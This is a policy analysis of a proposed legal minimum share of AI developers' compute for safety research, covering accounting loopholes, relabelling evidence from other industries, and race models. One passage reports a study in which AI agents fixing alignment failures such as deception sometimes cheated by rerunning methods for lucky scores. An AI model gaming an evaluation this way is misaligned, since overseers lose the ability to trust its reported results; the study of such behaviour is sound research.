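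The developer could reach 20 per cent of research compute on the narrow definition by moving $1.8 billion from other research to safety, or by buying another $2.25 billion of compute for safety. It could instead try to persuade the regulator to adopt the broad definition, which would cost the developer almost nothing.

### Choosing the base

Research compute is a natural base for a law about the balance between safety and capability research, but a developer can partly decide what counts as research. For example, its staff may use an unreleased model to write ordinary business software, and free public access can produce training data. If the invented developer moved $1 billion of such borderline work out of the research account, its broad share would rise from 20 to nearly 22 per cent even though it did no more safety research.

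If the safety requirement is a share of all compute, a developer cannot reduce it by moving work between accounts, because the total stays the same. The drawback is that the requirement grows with the customer business even if capability research does not. Under a 20 per cent rule, every extra $1 billion of compute for customers would require the developer to spend at least another $200 million on safety.

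A research budget includes staff pay, so it captures safety work that needs few chips. But AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, so a jump in the share price could change the fraction spent on safety even if nobody had changed jobs. Counting staff instead of money avoids this problem, but a developer could give product engineers safety job titles, or hire a large safety team and give it hardly any compute.

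Even compute is hard to measure in money, because a developer that owns its chips decides what to charge its own teams for them. Suppose the safety team uses 15 per cent of the chip-hours, and the developer charges it $3 an hour while charging every other team $2. Safety would then make up 21 per cent of recorded compute spending. Measuring chip-hours instead would prevent this, but the developer could still give the safety team its oldest chips. The regulator would need to adjust the hours for each chip's speed, which is easy enough when the manufacturer publishes that speed.

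The law also has to set the period over which spending is measured. One big training run could push a careful developer below the minimum if the period were a month, while a three-year period could let a developer neglect safety for a long time and promise to catch up. A year, with quarterly reports, seems a reasonable compromise.

### The FRONTIER Act's spending total

The FRONTIER Act, a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (text of 22 July 2026), defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". These amounts count regardless of how the company treats them for accounting or tax purposes, so a company can't shrink the total by spreading the cost of a purchase over several years.

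The definition works for deciding whether a developer is large enough for the stricter duties. The hypothetical developer's research compute and pay would come to $45 billion over the Act's 36 months, far above the $10 billion that helps define a very large developer. Relabeling some of its training as "evaluation" or "security" would not change the total, because the definition counts all three.

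A safety ratio requires those items to be counted separately. Under the Act's definition, the developer has spent $15 billion a year whether its safety work cost $0.6 billion, $2.4 billion or nothing. Lawmakers could use the total as a base, since it seems to leave out the cost of serving customers. But they could not count everything under "security" and "evaluation" as safety spending, because developers also evaluate models for other reasons, such as finding out which one writes the best code. The base might also jump in a year when a company bought $10 billion of chips, even though it would use them for several years.

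### The disputed work

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it arrives at its answers. Learning to recognise when a model was lying would be close to pure safety research. But the same kind of knowledge can help engineers design better networks. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. Later that year a Stanford-led group used a small test based on induction heads to find a weakness in a rival type of network, and redesigned the network to fix it.

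That is a poor reason to call the Anthropic work capability research. A definition that excluded every project with a possible commercial use would exclude most interpretability research, so the law should probably count such work as safety spending unless the project aims to make a model cheaper or more capable.

Training from human feedback, which makes models more useful as well as safer, is a bigger problem because far more money is involved. It makes up most of the $1 billion the hypothetical developer spends teaching models to follow instructions. A regulator could count part of this as safety spending, based on the proportion of training examples that concern safety. If a tenth of the examples dealt with dangerous requests, $100 million of the $1 billion would count, and the developer's broad share would fall from 20 to 12.5 per cent. The developer could then raise the proportion by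 adding thousands of nearly identical refusals, though a model that refuses too often is harder to sell.

India has a different test for separating social spending from ordinary business. Since the 2015 financial year, its larger companies have had to spend 2 per cent of their profits on social causes or explain why they did not. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) note in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* that the rules exclude anything a company would have spent in the normal course of business. Training a chatbot to follow instructions would not count as safety spending under that test, because few people would buy one that ignored them. Some security research would not count either, because companies protect their most valuable property anyway.

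Taken literally, though, the Indian test would penalize careful developers. A company could count the work of checking its models for dangerous abilities only if it had not already been doing it. A better test would exclude work that a developer would do even if it cared only about sales.

Automated safety research creates a newer problem. AI agents can now run experiments with little human help, so a developer that was short of its minimum in December could use up the missing compute by year's end by having thousands of agents run safety experiments. The experiments would be real and the logs accurate, even if nobody read the results. The developer might also claim the cost of building the agents, although agents that are good at safety experiments are probably good at capability experiments too. The law could count the compute that agents use on safety tasks but not the compute used to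 train them. It could also require a named researcher to review the results.

Developers could similarly argue that part of the cost of training their main models is a safety expense, because safety researchers need a frontier model to study. If the invented developer spent $4 billion on its main training run and assigned a tenth of that to safety, its narrow total would rise from $0.6 billion to $1 billion. None of that training cost should count, because the developer would have trained the model anyway.

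Even work that is clearly safety research can also advance capabilities. Gan observes that outsiders can detect and measure compute, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. To allow for spillover, the law could discount all safety spending by a fifth, the rate of spillover that AI Futures Project assumes. The invented developer's $2.4 billion would then count as $1.92 billion, or 16 per cent of research compute.

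Applying a single discount to all safety spending would be unfair to some projects, because testing whether a model can help someone make a virus probably adds almost nothing to the model's abilities, while training it from feedback adds a lot. Still, spillover from safety research into capabilities deserves more attention than the exact percentage spent on safety. In an economic model, Gan finds that fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless that research also advances capabilities.

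### What an auditor could see

An auditor could establish a good deal from a developer's records, but not always what a project was really for.

| Record | What it can show | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute logs | Which chips ran a job, for how long, and which team started it | The purpose of the job |
| Budgets and payroll | What the company paid, and who was on each team | How to divide shared costs and staff who do both kinds of work |
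| Project descriptions | The stated aim, and who approved the work | Whether that was the real aim, and whether commercial reasons alone would have justified the work |
| Results and code | What the researchers did and found | Whether it was useful, and how far it advanced capabilities |

The logs are probably the hardest of these to misread. But distinguishing training from other work would not be enough to identify safety spending, because safety and capability research both involve training and running models. For example, a test of a model's knowledge of nerve gas looks much like a test of its knowledge of tax law until someone reads the questions.

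An auditor might not find a set of chips reserved for safety, because a company like Anthropic manages its compute as a whole. Each job would therefore need a label showing whether it counts as safety work. The developer should have to attach the label before the job starts, when it may not yet know whether it will miss its minimum for safety spending. An auditor could then look for labels that changed later, particularly near the end of the year.

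Suppose the invented developer's $2.4 billion covers 300 projects. An auditor could examine the 50 largest and a random sample of the others, and ask two technical reviewers to classify each project without seeing the company's label. If the reviewers rejected projects worth 10 per cent of the money, the broad share would fall from 20 to 18 per cent. If they disagreed with each other about that 10 per cent, the regulator would know only that the true share lay between 18 and 20 per cent, and it would be hard to justify a large fine for falling short.

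An audit of safety spending would need an unusual mix of accountants and experts in frontier-model safety. The FRONTIER Act requires its auditors to have experience employing or hiring such experts, although its yearly audit covers a developer's safety framework rather than its spending.

Shared costs need a firm rule, and American health regulators have one. US insurers must spend a minimum share of their income on care, and may count work that improves its quality. Some also claimed overheads. *Prohibited Costs in QIA (§§ 438.8(e)(3)(i) and 457.1203(c))*, a summary of the rules by the consultancy Myers and Stauffer, lists rent, executives' salaries, marketing, company parties and wall art among the overheads that do not qualify. An expense qualifies only if it exclusively or primarily supports the quality of care. If a health plan in the public schemes the summary covers cannot separate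 its overheads from its quality work, the state should reject the whole claim.

An AI law could copy that last provision. A developer that could not separate the safety part of a training run from the rest would get no credit for any of the run, which would give it a strong reason to keep good records. The rule would be harsh on developers who train models from human feedback, where the safety part can be impossible to separate, but it would be much easier to enforce than one that required an estimate for every run.

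### Relabelling

The best evidence on relabelling comes from Chinese manufacturers. After 2008, China taxed the profits of qualifying high-tech companies at 15 per cent instead of the usual 25. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 3, 4 or 6 per cent of its sales on research, depending on its size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

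Unusually many companies reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size. For instance, small companies clustered at 6 per cent but not at 3 or 4. This showed that the tax cut was affecting what companies reported, but did not show whether they were doing more research.

To find that out, Chen and colleagues looked at the companies' other costs. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with costs such as office equipment and business travel. The other administrative expenses were suddenly lower among companies just above the threshold. At large companies the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. It looked as if some companies had reported ordinary office costs as research.

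Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of companies' decisions to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported research spending was relabelled. They acknowledge that some of the drop could have innocent causes, such as a company really moving money from administration into research or starting to record research it had previously missed.

Companies relabelled costs even though they had to pass a special audit to get the tax cut. The tax authority also held records of invoices between companies, which made it hard to invent spending altogether. But an invoice for a computer doesn't prove that a researcher used it.

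Of the three comparisons, this is the closest to an AI law, because research was a vague category that companies reported themselves. If the invented developer had relabelled 24 per cent of its $2.4 billion, the true safety share of its research compute would be about 15 per cent instead of 20. Relabelling could well be easier for an AI developer than for the Chinese manufacturers, who had to pass off office costs as research, because it would be passing off one kind of research as another, often done by the same people on the same chips.

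However, a regulator would have only a few companies to watch. Chen and colleagues find that a threshold scheme can limit relabelling better than a tax credit open to everyone, because the government can concentrate its checks on fewer companies. There would be too few developers to look for clusters in the data, as Chen and colleagues did, but an auditor could follow a single developer over time. If reported safety research doubled in the year the law took effect, product training fell by the same amount, and the teams and code stayed the same, the auditor would have reason to suspect relabelling. The auditor would need figures from before the law to make that comparison.

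An all-or-nothing threshold makes relabelling more tempting. A Chinese company at 2.9 per cent got nothing and one at 3 per cent got the full tax cut, so a small change in the accounts could be worth a great deal. An AI law could avoid this by making the penalty proportional to the shortfall. The developer would still gain from relabelling, but each relabelled dollar would reduce the penalty by the same amount.

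### Spending more without getting more

A developer could also meet its minimum honestly but waste the money. American health insurers show how this can happen. From 2011, the Affordable Care Act required them to spend at least 80 per cent of premiums from individuals and small employers on medical claims, and at least 85 per cent of premiums from large employers. An insurer that collected $100 in individual premiums and paid out $79 had to send its customers $1. Lawmakers hoped insurers would respond by lowering premiums.

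*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) used yearly accounts from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had usually been below the minimum with insurers that already met it or did not have to. In the individual market, claims costs at the first group rose about 7 per cent more than expected from their earlier trend and the other insurers' experience. By 2013 the gap was 11 per cent. Premiums showed no lasting fall. For employers' insurance, the estimated rise was only 2 per cent, and too imprecise to be sure of.

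An insurer that negotiated with hospitals and cut its claims from $80 to $79 had to pay for the negotiations and then give away the saving, so it had little reason to negotiate. Cicala and colleagues cannot tell how much of the extra spending came from laxer cost control and how much from more generous insurance, which would have benefited patients. They also cannot rule out that the Act's other changes had some effect, although enrolment did not shift enough to explain the result.

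Relabelling accounts for little of the rise in claims, because spending on quality improvement, the easiest category to stretch, was only about 1 per cent of premiums.

An AI developer would have a similar reason to waste money. Under a 20 per cent rule on research compute, each extra dollar of safety spending allows up to four dollars of other research. A developer that wanted to do more capability research could run a safety experiment on ten times as many examples as it needed, and the unneeded compute would still count as safety spending. A safety team that found a cheaper way to test models would make it harder for its employer to meet the minimum.

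The finding that insurers relabelled little is only weak evidence that AI developers would do the same. Most of an insurer's claims are payments to doctors and hospitals, who send bills and expect to be paid. A developer's safety team is part of the same company, and no outsider loses anything if the company mislabels the team's work.

AI developers compete for chips as well as customers, and when chips are scarce, wasting them means doing less research. That would discourage waste by a developer already above its minimum, but less so by one below it, because the law would not let that developer use those chips for capability research anyway.

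### Cutting back to the minimum

Companies that already spend more than a legal minimum may cut back when it takes effect, as happened under India's 2 per cent rule. Dharmapala and Khanna collected figures from 55 of the country's 100 largest companies, which had to disclose their social spending for the years before and after the rule took effect. The ten companies that had already met or exceeded the minimum cut their average spending from about 2.7 to 2.2 per cent of profits, while the 45 that had been below it raised theirs from about 0.8 to 1.5 per cent.

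Total spending by the 55 companies still rose, from 30.5 to 35.6 billion rupees, so the rule increased it. But ten companies is a very small group, and Dharmapala and Khanna had no comparison group because the rule applied to all large companies. Their tests suggested that the cuts were not just unusually high spending returning to normal.

Columbia Business School reports that a later working paper by Rajgopal and Tantri found a much larger fall, of 67 per cent, among companies that had volunteered such spending before the rule. Rajgopal and Tantri seem to think the legal duty weakened managers' own wish to do good. An article from the Indian School of Business gives more practical reasons. Generosity no longer made a company stand out once every large company had to spend, and it was hard to divide a project into compulsory and voluntary parts. In another Columbia Business School article,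 an Indian executive says that boards now discuss whether an activity counts as social spending instead of discussing what the company does.

Similarly, an AI developer that puts 10 per cent of its research compute into narrow safety work, partly to impress customers and recruits, might gradually cut that share towards a legal minimum of 5 per cent. Forbidding the cut would punish the developer for having done more than its rivals. Publishing each developer's actual share, and not just whether it met the minimum, would let those that exceed it keep some of the credit.

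The Indian rule differs from a minimum safety share. Companies could miss the target if they explained why, and the money went to causes such as schools and health, which have little to do with most companies' products. Safety research can help a developer sell its model, so a developer would have more reason than an Indian manufacturer to stay above the minimum, but also more opportunity to count what it was doing anyway. Even in India there were signs of this kind of substitution. Dharmapala and Khanna used data on nearly 4,000 companies to compare those under the rule with those outside it, and found that companies under the rule became less likely to advertise. Some of them may have been getting publicity from their social spending instead, although the evidence is weaker for smaller companies.

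More recent research suggests that the Indian rule did some good under the right conditions. *Beyond disclosure* (2026) compares Indian companies with similar ones abroad and finds better environmental and social ratings, as well as actual changes in waste and resource use. These improvements occurred only in companies that raised their spending substantially and set up independent, expert committees to oversee it. The committees may not have caused the improvements, since a company that takes the work seriously is more likely to appoint a good committee.

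An AI law could still borrow the idea by having a committee with a majority of outside researchers classify disputed projects before the developer uses the compute. At the invented developer, the committee would first have to classify the $1 billion for training models to follow instructions. If that doesn't count as safety spending, safety's share of research compute is below 12 per cent even under the broad definition.

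## Would a minimum safety share reduce the danger?

A minimum safety share would reduce the danger only if developers now spend too little on safety and spending more would make their models safer. This would be true even if auditors could ensure that every dollar a developer counted as safety spending paid for real safety research.

### Why developers might spend too little

A developer pays for all of its safety research and loses time to rivals while doing it. But if one of its models caused a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, and competition makes it worse.

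Suppose two developers compete for a lead worth $40 billion, and each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, that one has a three in four chance of winning. The risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if only one is, and 30 per cent if neither is. A catastrophe costs each developer $50 billion, whoever caused it. The table shows each developer's expected gain in billions of dollars.

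| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 15, B 15 | A 0, B 20 |
| **A is fast** | A 20, B 0 | A 5, B 5 |

(When both are careful, for instance, each expects half of $40 billion minus a tenth of $50 billion.)

A expects to make $5 billion more by being fast than by being careful, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and expect $5 billion each. A law that made both be careful would raise this to $15 billion each and cut everyone else's risk from 30 to 10 per cent. UChicago Harris (2026) suggests, in an article on its economists' research, that this may be one reason AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

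Going fast raises a developer's chance of winning by 25 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 10. It is therefore in the developer's interest as long as a quarter of the prize is more than a tenth of what the developer itself would lose in a catastrophe. With a $40 billion prize, that loss would have to exceed $100 billion for the developer to be better off being cautious without a law. The loss would be exactly $100 billion if the developer had to cover its rival's loss as well as its own, and far more if it also had to cover the public's losses.

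The law works less well if it binds only A. A then expects to gain nothing, while B goes fast and expects $20 billion. If B is no more dangerous a winner than A, the risk is 20 per cent, which is still lower than with no law. If B's better chance of winning added more than 10 percentage points to the risk, the law would do harm. B might be a foreign company, or a domestic one too small for the law to cover. RAND has modelled the race for AGI between countries and expects incentives to keep favouring faster development.

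### Gan's model of safety spending

The payoff table takes for granted that a careful developer is safer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much safer in the November 2026 paper on dividing up compute, given a long list of assumptions. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that beats the best human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. It works as follows:

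1. The developer's compute doubles every six months. At the start, 50 per cent goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.
2. Capability advances with the square root of the compute spent on it, and faster as the models themselves get better at research. Halving capability research's share delays the finish by only about four months, because the developer's compute keeps growing in the meantime.
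3. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

   speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

4. Each month carries some danger from using the current model and some from advancing to a stronger one. Knowledge shrinks both:

   monthly danger = (danger from use + danger from advancing) × e^(−knowledge)

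5. Adding up the monthly dangers gives the chance of a catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI.

With 5 per cent of compute in safety research, knowledge halves the danger of a given model about every eight months. Halving takes six months at 14.8 per cent and still takes nearly three at 100 per cent. Each extra unit of safety compute therefore speeds up the halving by less than the one before.

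Gan then lets a regulator take compute from customers, up to 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Capability research keeps its 50 per cent in every row of the table.

| Plan | Safety's share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Same share throughout | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

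Customers lose the same amount under all three safety plans, so the difference between 58 and 51 per cent comes entirely from timing. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because the developer has less compute then and its models are weaker. "Early" covers most of the period because progress speeds up sharply. The two-stage plan drops back to 5 per cent after about 12 months, and half the progress and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months.

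Part of the advantage of early spending in the model comes from the questionable assumption that learning depends on safety's *share* of compute and not on the amount. A developer that devotes a quarter of its chips to safety therefore learns as fast with a small stock as with one eight times the size. If the amount mattered too, late spending would look better.

These percentages are based on a worked example by AI Futures Project, not a forecast. The example supplies both the 75 per cent and the judgement that strict regulation would cut it to 40. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause, then sets the productivity of safety research so that the model reproduces the drop. Because this assumes that safety research works, the result can't be evidence that it does.

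The twelve-stage plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 per cent to 14 per cent, or from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent if the starting risk is lower. (Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent for a catastrophe, though not for this particular scenario.) The plan cuts the risk by roughly a third to a half in each case, but that is little help in judging whether the true figure is alarming. Gan also tried less favourable assumptions, in which safety research is less productive, carries over poorly to stronger models and also speeds up capability. Under these assumptions, a constant safety share at the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 98 per cent.

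### Taking the compute from capability research

A regulator could instead take the compute for safety from capability research. Each percentage point moved this way delays the end of capability research by about three days. Starting from the constant 14.8 per cent plan, a point taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more danger than a point taken from customers, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once capability research is finished.

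Whether the compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research depends mainly on how much of the developer's compute customers could use. If they could use 95 per cent of its chips straight away, they would lose a lot from delay, and Gan finds that the compute for safety should come from customers. If they could never use more than their original 45 per cent, they would lose little from delay, and some of the compute for safety should come from capability research. The best constant plan in that case gives capability research 40.7 per cent and safety 14.3 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 55 per cent instead of 58 per cent. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 per cent.

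A larger safety programme also strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last. The case is also stronger when research starts with a large share of compute. If that share is above 64 per cent, capability research is the better source however much compute customers could use. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take compute for extra safety work from capability research, because at least 73 per cent of its compute spending goes on something other than paying customers. That figure covers more than research, though, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

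### Developers that keep racing

So far the model has included only one developer, which does what it is told. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) has three developers compete. Each gains from finishing early, and a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of the main prize to 55 per cent, from one in three without a lead. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that all three choose to spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research, then changes the rules.

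| Rule | Capability research's share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety share of 10% for all | 59% | 68% |
| Safety share of 25% for all | 75% | 54% |
| One developer almost stops capability research | 35% at its two rivals | 57% |
| Common limit on capability research, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit, with no deadline | 0.06% | 6% |

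A minimum safety share helps, but developers respond by speeding up, because better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous to them and the prize for winning is as large as before. Gan's formulas imply that the 25 per cent safety share would have cut the chance of catastrophe to about 46 per cent if capability research had stayed at 50 per cent. The speed-up cancels more than a quarter of the benefit.

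At a 25 per cent safety share, the developers in the model leave nothing for customers, because Gan ignores the money they earn along the way. A real company with investors to satisfy wouldn't go that far, so the true response would probably be smaller. But the payoff table at the start was based on the assumption that a careful developer is also a slower one, and a rule on safety spending alone doesn't ensure that. Ensuring it would also require a limit on capability research, which AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers effectively sets.

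The strictest common limit in the table is close to a ban on capability research, and the same progress would take 69 months instead of 18. Gan calculates that this limit would best serve the three companies' joint interests, without counting harm to the public. This result depends heavily on the 75 per cent starting figure and on all three companies obeying the limit.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a simpler model of the same race. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and there are no customers to take resources from, so a minimum safety share would slow every firm it forced to spend more on safety. This difference is the main reason the two models give different results about how well a minimum would work. Its effect in practice therefore depends largely on whether developers could find the compute for safety without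 taking it from capability research.

The models also differ on what happens if one firm holds back alone. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda and her co-authors find that its rivals should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals slow only partly when one developer almost stops, and a little restraint can even make them speed up if the prize is modest compared with the rest of their business. In both models, more competitors make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors add that in a crowded market, firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

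### How much is worth spending?

A legislature could not use any of these models to work out how much spending on safety is worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people pay to avoid other dangers. At the usual valuation, an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 per cent of national output per person. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight.

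One per cent of American output is around $300 billion a year. Requiring Anthropic to put a quarter of all its compute into safety would cost about $4.5 billion a year at its early 2026 spending rate, and five companies of its size would spend about $22 billion between them. The proposed minimum shares are cheap on Jones's reasoning, but the $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely. Jones says that how much to spend depends on how effective the spending is, and a project that removes no risk isn't worth $1 million, however large the danger. The figures also support spending by society as a whole, and don't establish whether developers should do it themselves.

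### Can compute buy safety?

The best recent evidence comes from an August 2026 experiment in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The work comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result.

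Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests, whose questions the agents never saw. The agents could see one another's results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers kept back one more test that the agents didn't know about.

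The top method for each of the ten problems improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 per cent.

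That comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after each result, while the humans had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. The researchers accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

A second experiment was closer to a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's best attempt scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The audit covered only the same ten problems.

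Other Anthropic projects suggest that agents can do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures with little human help. Anthropic also reports that agents did better than human researchers on an open research problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

If agents can replace scarce researchers, a developer can turn chips into safety research much more directly than before. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150. But the low cost also weakens the case for a large minimum share. Five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips they used for training. Anthropic could already afford many thousands of such projects with what it seems to spend on safety. The study doesn't show that a hundred times the compute would have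 produced much better methods, and larger training datasets did not improve the scores.

Compute may matter more for harder problems. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked alone for days, so researchers would need many long runs just to observe them. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, where it is easier to tell whether a change has worked. A minimum share could support those long runs, though nobody has yet shown what researchers would learn from them.

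The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an old method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 affected the reported results, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Separately, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. A developer that met its minimum with large teams of agents would therefore have to spend part of that minimum on checking them.

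### Ideas, people and access

Critics of a minimum share can argue that safety research is short of things other than compute, such as good ideas. The August study offers some evidence against a shortage of ideas, since 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the problems in that study had a ready-made test. Nobody has a good test for whether people can supervise a system much cleverer than they are, so agents do not yet have a score to improve on that problem.

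Experienced staff may also be scarce. But OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known researchers and still struggled to get chips, so compute can be the bottleneck for a particular team even if it isn't for the whole field.

Researchers outside the companies often can't examine the newest models or learn how a company trained them, and giving the company's own safety team more chips doesn't change that.

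The benefit of a minimum share depends on how much of safety learning needs its own compute. In Gan's formula, half of it needs none, so raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent speeds up learning by 36 per cent. If nine tenths needed none, the same increase would speed it up by only 7 per cent. Slowing capability research would then be the better policy, because it gives people more time to think. Critics who say that safety research is limited mainly by ideas and staff therefore have a good argument against a minimum share, but the same argument supports slower development.

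Another difficulty is that safety work can spill over into capability and speed up development. In Gan's model, this spillover is the main reason a regulator might regret fixing a safety share early. Without spillover, the early choice adds at most 0.15 points to the chance of catastrophe at the 11.5 per cent budget, compared with the best choice in hindsight. With spillover, it adds as much as 5.9 points when customers can use all the compute freed at the end. Much of that is a missed opportunity, because customers lose less than the regulator expected and it could have required more safety for the same loss to them.

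### Effort and results

A minimum share measures effort rather than results, so a developer could spend the required amount for years, learn very little, and still obey the law while its models became more dangerous.

A regulator could instead limit the danger itself, for example by allowing each company at most a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the two approaches. If the law fixes how a developer divides its compute, the dates of new models are predictable, but the danger depends on how well safety research goes. Under a limit on danger, disappointing research delays new models instead.

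In Gan's scenario, the final model without any safety research would be 57 times as dangerous as a ceiling of about 1 per cent allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take 17 months if the developer devoted all its compute to safety. If development had to finish within 30 months, the developer could meet the ceiling only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. If it were less productive, the regulator would have to give up either the ceiling or the deadline. Under a minimum share, the developer would carry on, and nobody could detect the problem from its accounts.

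Supporters of a minimum share can reply that nobody knows how to measure a monthly chance of catastrophe. Gan agrees that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Two honest assessors might disagree by a factor of ten, while two auditors counting chip-hours should get nearly the same answer. Effort may therefore be the best measure a law can enforce for now. A minimum share would be easier to defend if developers also had to publish what the research found. The regulator could then cut the share when the work achieved little and limit capability research instead. Safety cases, in which a developer must argue that a particular model is safe, are a way to judge results without a single number.

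### A levy for outside research

A government could also tax developers and pay others to do safety research. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund it.

| | Minimum share | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the research | The developer | A public funder |
| What the auditor checks | Whether each project is for safety | How much compute the developer bought or used |
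| Access to the newest models | Full | Only what developers offer or the law requires |
| Who learns the results | The developer, unless it has to publish | Everyone, if the funder insists on publication |
| Likely waste | Padded or relabelled projects | Poor choice of grants, and slow payment |

A levy suits research that helps every developer. A company that pays for a better way to detect deception gets only part of the benefit if its rivals can copy the method, so it will tend to do too little of this work or keep the results private. A public funder has no such reason to limit the research or withhold the results. It would still have to decide what counts as safety research, but it could do so from funding applications, without searching a company's accounts.

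A levy of 5 per cent on Anthropic's compute spending would have raised about $450 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a full year's levy would employ about 3,000 researchers at the $150 an hour that the August study paid, with nothing left for chips. There may be far fewer people than that with the right experience, in which case much of the money would have to go on training new researchers and on compute, perhaps for agents like those in the study.

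But outsiders need the developer's help to study unreleased models, where the most worrying behaviour may appear first. Developers might also cut their own safety teams, arguing that they already pay for safety through the tax. And a tax on all compute would make safety experiments more expensive.

A heavy levy on developers could make the race more dangerous if there are only a few of them, though it might help in a crowded market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but in a market with few firms it also lowers the risk of disaster, because the firms spend part of the extra on safety. Their model also supports the case for a public AI project that puts safety before speed, since private rivals would then behave more cautiously. A levy could help to pay for one.

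A law could combine the two by letting developers meet part of their minimum share by providing compute and supervised access to unreleased models. Outside researchers would use these for projects that a public funder chose. Developers would lose control over that part of the research, and the researchers would get access that a levy alone can't provide.

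## What do opponents propose instead, and can one jurisdiction act alone?

Some opponents of the two rules want no new binding law. Others want a different kind of binding law. A smaller group wants governments to stop the most dangerous work, which it thinks both rules would allow to continue.

### The case against new law

President Trump said in September that the government already has enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). He wants to speed up AI development because of competition from China, and he dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

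The June export-control order against Anthropic's models partly supports him, since the government stopped a leading model without a new statute. But the order also shows the weakness of relying on old powers, as Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something*. Officials were apparently caught by surprise, and they improvised with powers that were not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. They could act only because they knew the model existed. Export controls would also do nothing about a developer that neglected its safety team.

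Trade groups made a more detailed case in 2025 against the California and New York bills, which are milder than either of the two rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said California's bill was burdensome, had vague reporting duties and was "untethered to measurable standards", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. He thought it could stifle frontier development without making it much safer. His criticism applies well to a minimum safety share, because people disagree about what counts as safety research, but poorly to a confidential notice, because engineers can measure compute and the form would be short.

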